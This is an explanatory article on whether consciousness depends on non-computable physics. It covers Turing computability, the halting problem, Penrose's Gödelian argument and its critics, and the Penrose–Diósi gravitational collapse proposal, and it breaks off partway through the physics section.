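# Could consciousness depend on non-computable physics? The arguments, the tests and the comparison with invoking God

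## What it means to say that a mind cannot be run on a computer

According to non-computable theories of consciousness, conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce, however much time and memory it has. Their best-known defender is the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued for this view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He also worked with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff on where in the brain such a process might take place. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019), Penrose described the common scientific view as being that a suitable computation could in principle simulate the actions of a human brain, and he disagreed with it. His critics answer that nobody could test his alternative, and that it works like an appeal to God made to avoid a simpler explanation.

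The dispute is about what programs can do in principle, regardless of the speed or price of actual machines. It therefore requires a definition of "program" that does not depend on any particular machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave one in 1936.

### Turing machines and computable functions

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums by rote. To describe exactly what such a person can achieve by following rules, Turing imagined a device with a paper tape divided into squares and a head that sits over one square at a time. The philosopher Jack Copeland's *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* lists its six basic operations: move the tape one square left, move it one square right, read the symbol under the head, write a symbol there, change internal state, and halt. The device has finitely many internal states, and its program is a finite table of entries such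 as "in this state, on this symbol, do this and go into that state". To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine moves along the row until it reaches a blank square, writes a stroke and halts. Long multiplication needs a much bigger table but uses the same six operations.

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. It is computable if some Turing machine, given any of the inputs, eventually halts with the right output on its tape. A number with endless decimals is also computable if a Turing machine can print its decimals one after another. Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists π, e and every fraction among its examples of computable numbers.

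Turing also described a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds a description of the other machine as a list of instructions, which it carries out step by step. Ordinary digital computers are equivalent to this universal machine except that their memory is limited, so results about Turing machines also apply to laptops and data centres.

There must be functions that no Turing machine can compute, because there are more functions than programs. All possible programs can be put in a numbered list. The German mathematician Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, so most real numbers have no program that prints them, and the same is true of functions. The halting problem provides an interesting example of a function that no program computes, which the counting argument does not.

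### A question no program can settle

Some programs stop and some run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever halt, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, has been open since 1742. There is a short proof that no single program can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually halts on that input.

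1. Suppose that someone has written the checker, and call it H. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always finishes. It prints "halts" if P halts on x, and "loops" if P runs forever on x.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text. (There is nothing odd in this. A word-counting program can count the words in its own text.)
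3. Write D so that it does the opposite of what H predicts. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops.
4. Now run D on D's own text. If D halts, then H, which is always right, must have printed "halts", and in that case D loops forever. If D loops forever, then H must have printed "loops", and in that case D stops.
5. Both possibilities contradict themselves. Getting from H to D took only ordinary programming, so the mistake was to suppose that H exists.

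If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. But this method can never establish that a program loops forever, because one that has run for a billion steps might halt at the next.

The proof rules out only a single program that is right about every case. People can see at a glance that many particular programs halt, and for any finite list of programs there is a lookup table with all the right answers, though perhaps nobody knows which table it is. Being non-computable also does not make something lawless or supernatural. The halting function has the value 1 if machine number x halts on input y, and 0 if it does not, so every pair of numbers has exactly one correct value. Copeland uses this example against philosophers who assume that a computer can reproduce any sufficiently orderly pattern, since the halting function is completely orderly and no computer can reproduce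 it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the logician Martin Davis formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s, though textbooks usually credit it to Turing. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) proved the closely related result that no rule-following method can decide, for every formula, whether it follows from the axioms of elementary logic.

### Oracles

Turing then asked what a machine could do if it had help with questions of this kind. In his 1938 doctoral thesis he added a black box, which he called an oracle, to the Turing machine. When the program enters a special state, the oracle reads a marked string of symbols on the tape as a question and answers 1 or 0 by putting the machine into one of two further states. With an oracle for the halting function, a machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture with a single question. Turing did not explain how an oracle might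 work. He was classifying mathematical problems, and whether anyone could build an oracle did not matter for that purpose.

An oracle machine is still limited. The proof above still works if H and D can both consult the oracle, so no machine with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for all such machines. That takes a stronger oracle, and machines with that oracle have a halting problem of their own. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, describe the resulting endless hierarchy and note that there are also grades of difficulty between ordinary Turing machines and the lowest halting oracle. Saying only that a brain does something non-computable therefore leaves open how far beyond a Turing machine the brain is supposed to reach.

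### From functions to physical processes

Computability is defined for mathematical functions, so a separate term is needed for physical processes such as those in brains. A process is Turing-emulable if some program can reproduce its behaviour, or the probabilities of its behaviour, to any required accuracy. The definition does not require a perfect match because, as the physicist David Deutsch pointed out in 1985, a machine working in discrete steps can never perfectly match a system whose quantities vary continuously. Requiring perfection would make even a swinging pendulum non-emulable, so the term could not be used to single out brains.

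Emulation in this sense covers only behaviour. A program that emulates a storm outputs the right pressures and wind speeds, but it doesn't produce any wind or rain. The definition leaves open whether a program that emulated a brain would be conscious.

Emulating a process is also different from answering every question about it. A Turing machine can emulate a universal Turing machine by copying each of its steps, yet no program can determine, for every input, whether the universal machine will ever halt. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (2019), use this example to warn that an uncomputable question about a physical system does not by itself make the system's behaviour uncomputable. An argument that no program can emulate a brain therefore has to show something about what the brain does from moment to moment.

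Randomness, chaos, continuous quantities, quantum effects and sheer difficulty do not by themselves make a process non-computable. No program can print an endless random sequence, but under the definition a random process is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially and ruin long forecasts, but a program that starts from more digits stays close to the true path for longer. A continuous quantity can have infinitely many decimal places, but a program can use as many as the required accuracy calls for. The standard equation of quantum mechanics yields probabilities that a program can calculate, though the amount of calculation grows extremely fast as the number of particles increases. A calculation that would outlast the Sun is still computable, whereas no program can solve the halting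 problem, however long it runs.

Penrose agrees with much of this but has a reservation about chaos. In *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, Penrose (2012) wrote that simulating a chaotic system gives an outcome that could have happened, which may be all that anyone wants. But he is not convinced that ever-better approximations are enough to predict the outcome that does happen, as weather forecasting aims to do. For a copy of a mind, a plausible outcome would arguably be enough, since a person whose thoughts took one of several courses open to them would still be thinking.

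### Two theses under one name

The Church–Turing thesis does not prove that a computer can simulate a brain, though people often cite it as proof. This mistake is known as the Church–Turing fallacy.

The thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The rules must be exact and finite in number, lead to the result in a finite number of steps, and require no insight or ingenuity from a person following them with pencil and paper. Turing's main argument was an analysis of how a clerk calculates. A clerk can tell apart only so many symbols and take in only so many squares at a glance, and only finitely many "states of mind" matter to the calculation, so a Turing machine can match each step the clerk takes. Church's definitions of calculability gave the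 thesis a different kind of support, because they looked nothing like Turing's but turned out to cover exactly the same functions of whole numbers.

Turing did not think this amounted to a mathematical proof. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland quotes him as placing a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". The logician Kurt Gödel greatly admired Turing's analysis but later objected to one of its premises. He wrote that the mind is "constantly developing", so its states need not be limited to a fixed finite number. Still, few people in the dispute over consciousness reject the thesis. Penrose accepts it in its original sense in his 2012 foreword, and treats whether the universe operates within those limits as a separate question.

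The separate physical Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can emulate every physical process. Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. The 1936 arguments don't support it, because they rest on facts about human clerks. Suppose a machine takes one second over its first step, half a second over the next, a quarter over the one after, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two seconds. It writes 0 on a chosen square, then imitates another program, and changes the 0 to 1 if that program halts. After two seconds, the square holds the correct value of the halting function for that program. Turing's proofs don't rule out such a machine, so if it is impossible, it is because of the laws of physics.

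Copeland uses the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for inferring from the 1936 thesis, or from anything Church or Turing proved, that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. He finds this inference in the work of John Searle, a philosopher known for attacking the idea that minds are programs, and in that of Paul and Patricia Churchland, who are more sympathetic to computational accounts of the mind. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, Gualtiero Piccinini reported that he was astonished to find it in his own published encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence.

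Penrose attributed to Turing the view that all physical action, including a brain's, reduces to the action of a Turing machine. Turing seems to have been more careful than that. Copeland and colleagues reply that he never endorsed this view, and they cite a 1951 BBC radio lecture in which he suggested that quantum mechanics might make it impossible for a computer to simulate the brain.

So the physical thesis has to rest on evidence from physics. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that it is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to declare it true. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends a more modest thesis, which covers only physical processes that a finite observer could use to compute something, and he judges the proposed counterexamples far from sufficient to refute it. Even if he is right, the question about the brain stays open, because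 a brain might do something non-computable that nobody could use to compute anything. People who believe that brains are Turing-emulable can cite a long record of successful simulation, but they have no theorem that proves it.

### Penrose's four positions

In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose sorted opinions about consciousness and computation into four positions.

- A: Running the right computation produces consciousness.
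- B: A program can simulate the brain's behaviour, but the simulation is not conscious.
- C: The brain's physical action produces consciousness, and no program can even simulate that action.
- D: Consciousness has no scientific explanation.

Someone who holds A and someone who holds B can agree about everything a computer can be made to do and still disagree about whether it is conscious. They could watch the same simulated brain chat, grieve and prove theorems, and agree on every output. Searle is the usual example of someone who holds B. Copeland reports that people defend B with comparisons to hurricanes and the digestion of pizza, which a program may be able to simulate perfectly even though neither is itself a computation.

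Penrose holds C. In a talk recorded by the University of Oxford, he said that no computation, however complicated, would evoke consciousness or do the things that consciousness is for. A supporter of B could agree with the first claim. The second makes his view C, because it implies that a programmed imitation of a person would at some point behave differently from the original. C also commits Penrose to a claim about physics, because if the brain is a physical system and no program can emulate it, the physical Church–Turing thesis is false.

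He rejects D just as firmly. The Gifford Archives' summary of the book contrasts his view with the belief that consciousness cannot be explained in "physical, computational, or any other scientific terms". Penrose thinks that science can explain it but does not yet have the tools. Gödel came closer to D when he suggested that the brain is "a computing machine connected with a spirit".

A reviewer in Plus Magazine suspected that Penrose wanted the list to be exhaustive so that he could establish his own view by eliminating the others. Eliminating them would prove less than it seems to, because C covers very different theories. Copeland points out that the brain might be an oracle machine, which processes symbols step by step under the control of a program but has one or more basic operations that no Turing machine can carry out. This is a version of C by the definitions above, because no ordinary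 program could simulate such a brain. But it is much closer in spirit to A, since the mind would still come from running the right program, on a more powerful kind of machine. Some process in the brain could also be non-computable but irrelevant to consciousness, so a defender of C needs consciousness to depend on the non-computable process.

In a 2013 blog post, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci asked people to stop treating the Church–Turing thesis as a decisive argument. A reader replied that programs can simulate every known law of physics to arbitrary precision, and that a machine able to do more would have to work by "magic". Defenders of non-computable processes appeal instead to undiscovered physics. Penrose (1990) expected non-computable action only in an area where present theory has an important gap. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a hostile review of *Shadows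 of the Mind*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) did not object to new physics as such, but he disputed the claim that minds require it.

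## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's case for new physics in the brain begins with the claim that mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could establish. He concludes that something in their brains must be non-computable. The argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Everyone in the dispute accepts the theorem, but few logicians think it has this consequence. In his preface to *Humans, Machines, and Gödel*, a 2020 issue of the journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, Roman Kossak reports that logicians analysed the argument thoroughly and rejected it. Penrose knew the standard objections when he wrote *Shadows of the Mind*, and he spends much of the book trying to answer them.

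### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference, stated so exactly that a program can check whether any text is a proof. Peano Arithmetic, a standard example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers and for mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language.

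Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that no consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. For any such system F, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F has no proof of G(F). If F did prove G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because F can verify any particular proof by calculation. But that amounts to proving the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

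Penrose needs only the result that F cannot prove G(F), as the logician Feferman (1995) pointed out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*. Showing that F also cannot refute G(F) requires a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency.

By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning above is elementary enough for F to carry out, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which a consistent F cannot do.

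Each of Gödel's theorems limits one system at a time. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a hierarchy of systems in which each one proves the consistency of the one below. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger system, can prove it. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on. Gödel's theorems also apply to programs, because a program can print all the theorems of a formal system, and any program that prints theorems corresponds to some formal system.

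### Lucas's contest and Penrose's halting version

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents his argument as a response to an opponent who claims that the human mind is some particular Turing machine. Lucas finds the corresponding formal system and constructs its Gödel sentence. The machine cannot produce this sentence as a truth of arithmetic, but Lucas can see that it is true, so he is not that machine. The opponent might add the sentence to the machine's stock of theorems, but this creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument. One difference is enough to refute the claim that a given mind is a given machine, and Lucas did not claim that minds are better than machines in general.

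Penrose learned about the theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952–53. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine reviewers of his book, Penrose (1996) recalled that he had been close to believing that the mind is a program before the course, and that the theorem changed his view. His own version of the argument is about whether computations halt. The steps below follow the summary by a hostile reviewer, the computer scientist McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*.

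1. Number all the programs that take a whole number as input. Write C(q, n) for the computation that program q performs on input n.
2. Suppose that a program A contains every method by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never halts. Given q and n, A stops if it establishes that C(q, n) runs forever. If it reaches no conclusion, A itself runs forever.
3. Suppose also that A is sound. Whenever it stops, C(q, n) really does run forever.
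4. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines program n running on input n. This computation depends on a single number, so it is somewhere on the list. If it is program k, then C(k, n) is the same computation as A(n, n), for every n.
5. Now let n be k. C(k, k) is the same computation as A(k, k), so A is examining its own run.
6. If A(k, k) stopped, then C(k, k) would run forever, because A is sound. But these are one computation, and it cannot both stop and run forever. So it never stops.
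7. A has therefore failed to establish that C(k, k) runs forever. We have just established it. So A does not contain every method that mathematicians have.

The halting proof in the previous section was about a checker that answers every question. The requirement on A is weaker, since A may run forever without answering, but if A is sound, it must still miss at least one case.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. McDermott calls the argument convincing, and the philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, also accepts the conclusion. Neither thinks it threatens the idea that the mind is a program. McDermott's reason is that mathematicians make mistakes, and Chalmers's is that we might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

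### Can we know that the procedure is sound?

We can conclude in step 7 that C(k, k) runs forever only because we assumed in step 3 that A is sound. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that if A is sound, then C(k, k) runs forever. A program can prove this conditional too, but it cannot prove its own soundness. So to do better than A, a person has to be able to tell that A is sound.

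People can recognize that some systems are consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano Arithmetic is, for example, but a program equipped with second-order arithmetic can prove it. To separate minds from all programs, Penrose needs people to recognize the consistency of a program that captures everything they can prove. Suppose someone gives a mathematician a billion-line program and tells her that it reproduces her mathematical abilities exactly. She may trust her own reasoning and still not know whether the program always gives correct answers. Chalmers remarks that the system might be as complex as a brain, and that there is no reason to expect people could determine its consistency by looking at it.

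The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that if we are consistent machines, the second incompleteness theorem prevents us from proving that we are consistent, and without that proof we have no right to assert our own Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he raised this with Lucas in conversation before Lucas's 1961 paper appeared. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that we might be unable even to write the sentence down, since this requires a detailed understanding of our own program. He thought Lucas could conclude at most that either no formal system captures all of human arithmetic, or any system that does is too complicated for humans to understand.

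Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence. He also pointed out that someone can prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic. But such a proof relies on further assumptions, which must also be consistent, and a person cannot check all of their own methods from outside. Lucas also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if we must, the assumption could still be false.

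Feferman criticized Penrose's argument but shared part of his outlook. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and he agreed that mathematicians do not work through proofs mechanically. Yet he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his conviction. He listed technical errors in the book, most of which involved confusing different strengths of consistency. Penrose accepted these corrections, and both men agreed that the errors did not undermine Penrose's main argument.

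Feferman's more serious complaint was about Penrose's view that we come to trust a formal system by understanding what its axioms mean and seeing that they are true. Feferman answered that logicians can also justify a system by showing that it is consistent if some more secure system is. He added that all the mathematics used in science appears to need nothing stronger than Peano Arithmetic, so confidence in ordinary mathematics does not depend on special insight into infinite sets.

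Penrose tried to supply the missing premise. He argued that if F captured our reasoning, we could check that it is sound, because we would find its axioms obviously true and would hardly rely on rules of inference that we thought dubious. Chalmers replied that this works only if F looks like the systems in logic textbooks. A simulation of a whole brain would instead take in a statement, run for a long time and output "yes" or "no". Logicians have a theorem for converting any such program into axioms and rules with the same results, but a single rule might be as complicated as the original program.

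In his 1996 reply Penrose granted that such an unfathomable program is logically possible. He thinks it far-fetched, because it would have to handle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions were of no use to our ancestors. He says natural selection must instead have favoured a general capacity for understanding. But someone who thinks the mind is a program can likewise say that selection favoured a general-purpose reasoning program, and that higher mathematics came as a by-product. Penrose can reject this only if he already has a reason to think general understanding cannot be a program, and the Gödelian argument was meant to provide that reason.

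### Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He considered an idealised human mind that never makes mistakes and has no limits on time or memory. Suppose that some formal system proves exactly the statements that this mind can prove. The mind proves only truths, so the system is sound, and by the incompleteness theorem there is an arithmetical truth that neither the system nor the mind can prove. So either no formal system matches the idealised mind, or there are arithmetical truths that the mind cannot prove, or both.

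This leaves room for a machine that matches the mind, as long as we can never know with mathematical certainty that everything it proves is correct. Gödel said that the mind would then be a machine that cannot completely understand its own functioning and mistakes this inability for boundlessness. Lucas's critics think he made roughly this mistake.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth lies beyond it, but he did not claim to have proved this. He hoped that a proof would come once logicians had resolved certain paradoxes about self-applicable concepts such as truth. The brain seemed to him to be a finite machine made of neurons, so if the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be reducible to the brain. Penrose, by contrast, attributes the mind to the brain but denies that the brain is that kind of machine. A proof that the mind surpasses every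 machine would therefore not settle whether to look for new physics or for a spirit.

The either-or conclusion may itself be insecure. Feferman quotes a warning by the philosopher George Boolos that it is unclear what it means to call a mind a finite machine. Koellner tried to clarify this by writing explicit axioms for what the idealised mind can prove. The axioms are extremely favourable to Lucas and Penrose, since they assume that the mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. They also assume that it draws all the consequences of what it knows, is never wrong, and knows that it knows whatever it knows.

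Gödel's either-or conclusion can be proved from these axioms together with standard ones for arithmetic and truth. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the same axioms cannot be used to prove that the mind surpasses every formal system. Since the axioms appear to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, Koellner concludes that their arguments need another premise to succeed.

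### Mathematicians make mistakes

Turing had found a different way out before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture he said that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. The halting argument depends on infallibility, because step 3 assumes that A never errs. A program that sometimes errs might stop on its own case and be wrong, and then there is no contradiction.

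McDermott thinks that nobody should have expected mathematicians to embody a sound procedure. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map, and it was eleven years before Percy Heawood exposed the flaw in 1890.

Lucas had replied to such objections that human inconsistencies are mistakes, not policies. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people don't. But programs need not reason by standard logic. McDermott describes a program that answers "P and not-P" to every statement P, except that it answers "false" to "the earth is flat" and "true" to "the earth is not flat". Its output is full of contradictions, but it runs well and does not assert everything.

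Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is interested in what they could establish in principle. He imagines robot mathematicians that put a star on any conclusion they regard as unassailable. Some starred conclusions might still be wrong because of chance events, so Penrose considers all the possible versions of a robot and its surroundings, and lets the majority outvote those that make mistakes. McDermott objects that mathematicians learn from teachers and depend on colleagues, so the simulation would have to include these people too. The result, he argues, would be billions of simulated universes that nobody has any reason to regard as one sound reasoner.

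Penrose responded that McDermott had ignored his central argument. Only finitely many starred statements matter in his construction, and he thinks it would take a kind of conspiracy for every computational method to fail to remove the errors among them. Some lookup table lists those errors correctly, but the robots cannot use it unless they know which table it is, so they again face the problem of knowing that a procedure is sound.

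Falling back on an ideal also weakens the argument's link with physics, because physics has to account for actual brains, which prove a limited number of theorems and get some of them wrong. Penrose admits that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is not. He asks how they could then get anywhere near the ideal. One possible answer is that ordinary programs routinely approach non-computable ideals. No program solves the halting problem, but a program can settle many cases of it, and a better program can settle more.

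Chalmers chose not to rely on human error to rebut Penrose's argument. He reasoned that if human error were the argument's only flaw, no sound program could match our arithmetical abilities, and our unsoundness would somehow be essential to our seeing that Gödel sentences are true. He found that implausible, so he was willing to grant that we are fundamentally sound despite our slips, and he looked for another flaw.

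### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which nearly all the reviewers overlooked. Penrose uses "I am F" as shorthand for the claim that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to humans. The argument is meant to work even if F is too complicated for anyone to inspect. A mathematician who is shown F reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
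2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. Therefore the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′), and I used only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′.
5. So F′ both can and cannot establish G(F′). The supposition has led to a contradiction, and I am not F.

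The same reasoning applies to any other system. Chalmers thought this argument far better than the earlier ones, because the mathematician infers that F is sound from the supposition that she is F, without having to examine F.

He argues that the problem lies in step 1, where the mathematician takes it as known that her own methods are sound. Adapting a suggestion from the computer scientist Daryl McCullough, he showed that this leads to a contradiction even without supposing that she is a formal system. He assumed that she can do ordinary arithmetic, can tell what she believes, knows that she draws simple logical consequences, and is certain that she never believes a contradiction. Gödel's method gives a sentence S that is true exactly when she does not believe S, and she can prove this equivalence.

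She can now argue that if she believed S, she would also believe that she does not believe it, because of the equivalence. She would also be aware of believing S, so she would believe a contradiction. She is certain that she never believes a contradiction, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But then S is true, by the equivalence. She has proved S, so she believes it, which contradicts her conclusion that she does not.

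This derivation doesn't involve programs, so it would lead a reasoner with an immaterial soul into the same contradiction. Penrose blamed his contradiction on the supposition "I am F", but since a similar contradiction arises without it, Chalmers thinks we should give up the claim to know our own soundness. We may well be sound, but we can't be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

Penrose called this conclusion "far too drastic". He replied that mathematicians do trust their methods of proof, and that they can do so without paradox if they restrict the kind of statement they are judging. He considers only statements that a particular computation never halts, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and asks us to imagine a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This reasoner can safely believe in its own soundness because it never has to assert or deny Chalmers's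 sentence S, which is about the reasoner's beliefs rather than about whether a computation halts.

This shows that some reasoners can trust themselves without contradiction. But to reach G(F′), the mathematician in Penrose's argument has to reason with "I am F" and "my methods are sound", and neither is a statement about halting. So Penrose needs rules for reasoning about truth and provability that are strong enough for his argument but do not reintroduce the paradox.

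In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) looked for such rules. The argument needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences which themselves mention truth, and a similarly unrestricted concept of what is humanly provable. Unrestricted truth can lead to contradictions through sentences like "this sentence is not true". Koellner identified a natural system with both concepts, which he calls DTK, and proved that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, but neither of the two alternatives can be proved or refuted there. The same holds under stronger principles about human provability, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would make the argument valid. He notes that Penrose has continued to defend it, for instance in a 2006 address for Gödel's centenary, published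 in 2011.

Another reason to side with Chalmers is that Penrose's reasoning, as he accepts, applies equally well to oracle machines. If it shows that we are not Turing machines, it also shows that we are not Turing machines with a halting oracle, or with the stronger oracle above that, and so on up a very long hierarchy. Penrose concludes that the missing physics must lie beyond all of these, and that understanding is "something very mysterious". One could also conclude that the argument has no special connection with computers. If it rules out each more powerful machine in the same way, the fault probably lies in an assumption that all the cases share, and every version assumes that the reasoner knows its own methods are sound.

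### From mathematical insight to consciousness

Even if Penrose is right about mathematics, he would still have to extend his argument from mathematical insight to consciousness. In his 1996 reply, he says that understanding is the only aspect of consciousness for which he has been able to argue that non-computable ingredients are necessary, though he believes the other aspects need them too. He places understanding somewhere between free will and passive awareness, so he expects whatever explains it to help explain both.

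McDermott objects that this treats insight, awareness and free will as products of a single attribute, and he asks how it applies to five-year-old children. Penrose can answer that mathematical insight is a refined form of a general understanding that children also have. Even so, a toothache is a conscious experience that doesn't seem to involve understanding of any kind. The non-computable process might also be unconscious. Penrose accepts that unconscious processes are important in human behaviour, and mathematicians' insights could depend on them. He offers an impression rather than an argument for placing the crucial process in the conscious mind, saying that relating to mathematical ideals "seems to require" it.

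Penrose finds it hard to see why running a program should produce an inner life, and proposes that quantum processes in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, produce it instead. Chalmers also objects that it is no easier to see why those processes should produce one. An uncomputable process could help to explain behaviour that no program can reproduce, but it would not help to explain why anyone feels anything. Penrose replies that a radically new theory might change the questions people ask about this mystery, though he does not claim that finding the right physics would solve it by itself.

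### What computers can do

Besides his logical argument, Penrose points to things that computers do badly. One example is a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The results separated people from computers almost completely. Penrose also expected that sensitive enough questioning would, at least in most cases, expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation of the robot mathematician in his book.

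Language models now hold conversations of roughly that sort, and in 2020 Kossak was already describing computer-assisted proofs as becoming routine. Each time a program proves something that was supposed to require human insight, it becomes harder to cite mathematicians' achievements as a sign that they have something programs lack.

Such successes do not affect the logical argument, which is about everything that mathematicians could establish in principle. A sound program that has proved a thousand new theorems still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. If a program makes mistakes, the argument does not apply to it, for the same reason that it does not apply to Kempe. Failures by programs would not help Penrose much either, since a better program might succeed. McDermott holds that there could one day be algorithms "just as good, and just as fallible" as human mathematicians, and no version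 of the incompleteness theorem rules that out.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related point about evidence. Everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program would output exactly the same thing. Penrose replied that the data on the planets are finite too, yet astronomers can still draw conclusions about gravity from them. Besides, a table of ready-made answers to every possible question would be absurdly large, and whoever filled it with correct answers to mathematical questions would need the understanding that the program is meant to replace.

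This is a good reply to the idea of a giant table. A defender of Penrose might extend it to systems that learn from human writing, arguing that they borrow their understanding from the mathematicians whose proofs they have learned from. That is harder to maintain when a system solves a problem that nobody had solved, because there was no solution to borrow. The defender would have to say that the system borrowed a general ability to find proofs, which would concede that a program can have that ability.

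## Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory and its tests

If Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem succeeds, the brain must use new, non-computable physics. In his 2012 foreword, Penrose wrote that he could see only one large gap in present theory where such physics might belong, between how quantum systems develop on their own and what people find when they measure them.

### Superposition and collapse

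Quantum mechanics describes a system, such as an atom, by its quantum state. While nothing disturbs the system, its state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. The state is often a superposition, which combines alternatives such as "the atom is here" and "the atom is there". Each alternative has a number called its amplitude. The alternatives can interfere like waves, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others, so a superposition doesn't just reflect ignorance about where the atom is.

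A measurement always gives a single result. To account for this, physicists apply a separate rule when someone makes a measurement: the state jumps to one of the alternatives. This jump is called the collapse, or reduction, of the state, and the Schrödinger equation never produces it. The probability of each alternative is the square of the size of its amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 36% and 64%.

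Penrose regards this as a plain contradiction within quantum mechanics, but many physicists do not. On the many-worlds view, which goes back to Hugh Everett, the state never collapses. Every outcome occurs, and each version of the observer sees one of them. Penrose replies that this fails to describe the world people observe, where something very much like collapse happens. The physicist Max Tegmark, who sides with Everett, wrote in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) that no experiment suggests the Schrödinger equation needs changing. If he is right and collapse never happens, the process that Penrose's new physics is meant to govern does not exist.

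### Collapse caused by gravity

In Penrose's proposal, objective reduction, collapse is a physical event that is caused by gravity and needs no observer. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, every mass curves the space and time around it, so a speck of dust in a superposition of two places creates a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) summarise his reasoning in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* Quantum theory needs a definite notion of time to describe how a state changes, and a superposition of spacetimes does not supply one. Penrose infers that the superposition is unstable and settles into one alternative. Lajos Diósi, a co-author of the paper, had reached the same estimate of the collapse time as Penrose by a different route.

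The estimate is

τ ≈ ħ / E

where τ is the average time before collapse and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two superposed states. To find it, subtract one distribution of mass from the other and calculate the gravitational energy of what remains. For a solid lump in two places, E is the energy it would take to pull two copies of the lump apart against their mutual gravity, from lying exactly on top of each other to the two positions in the superposition. Heavier lumps and wider separations give a larger E and a faster collapse.

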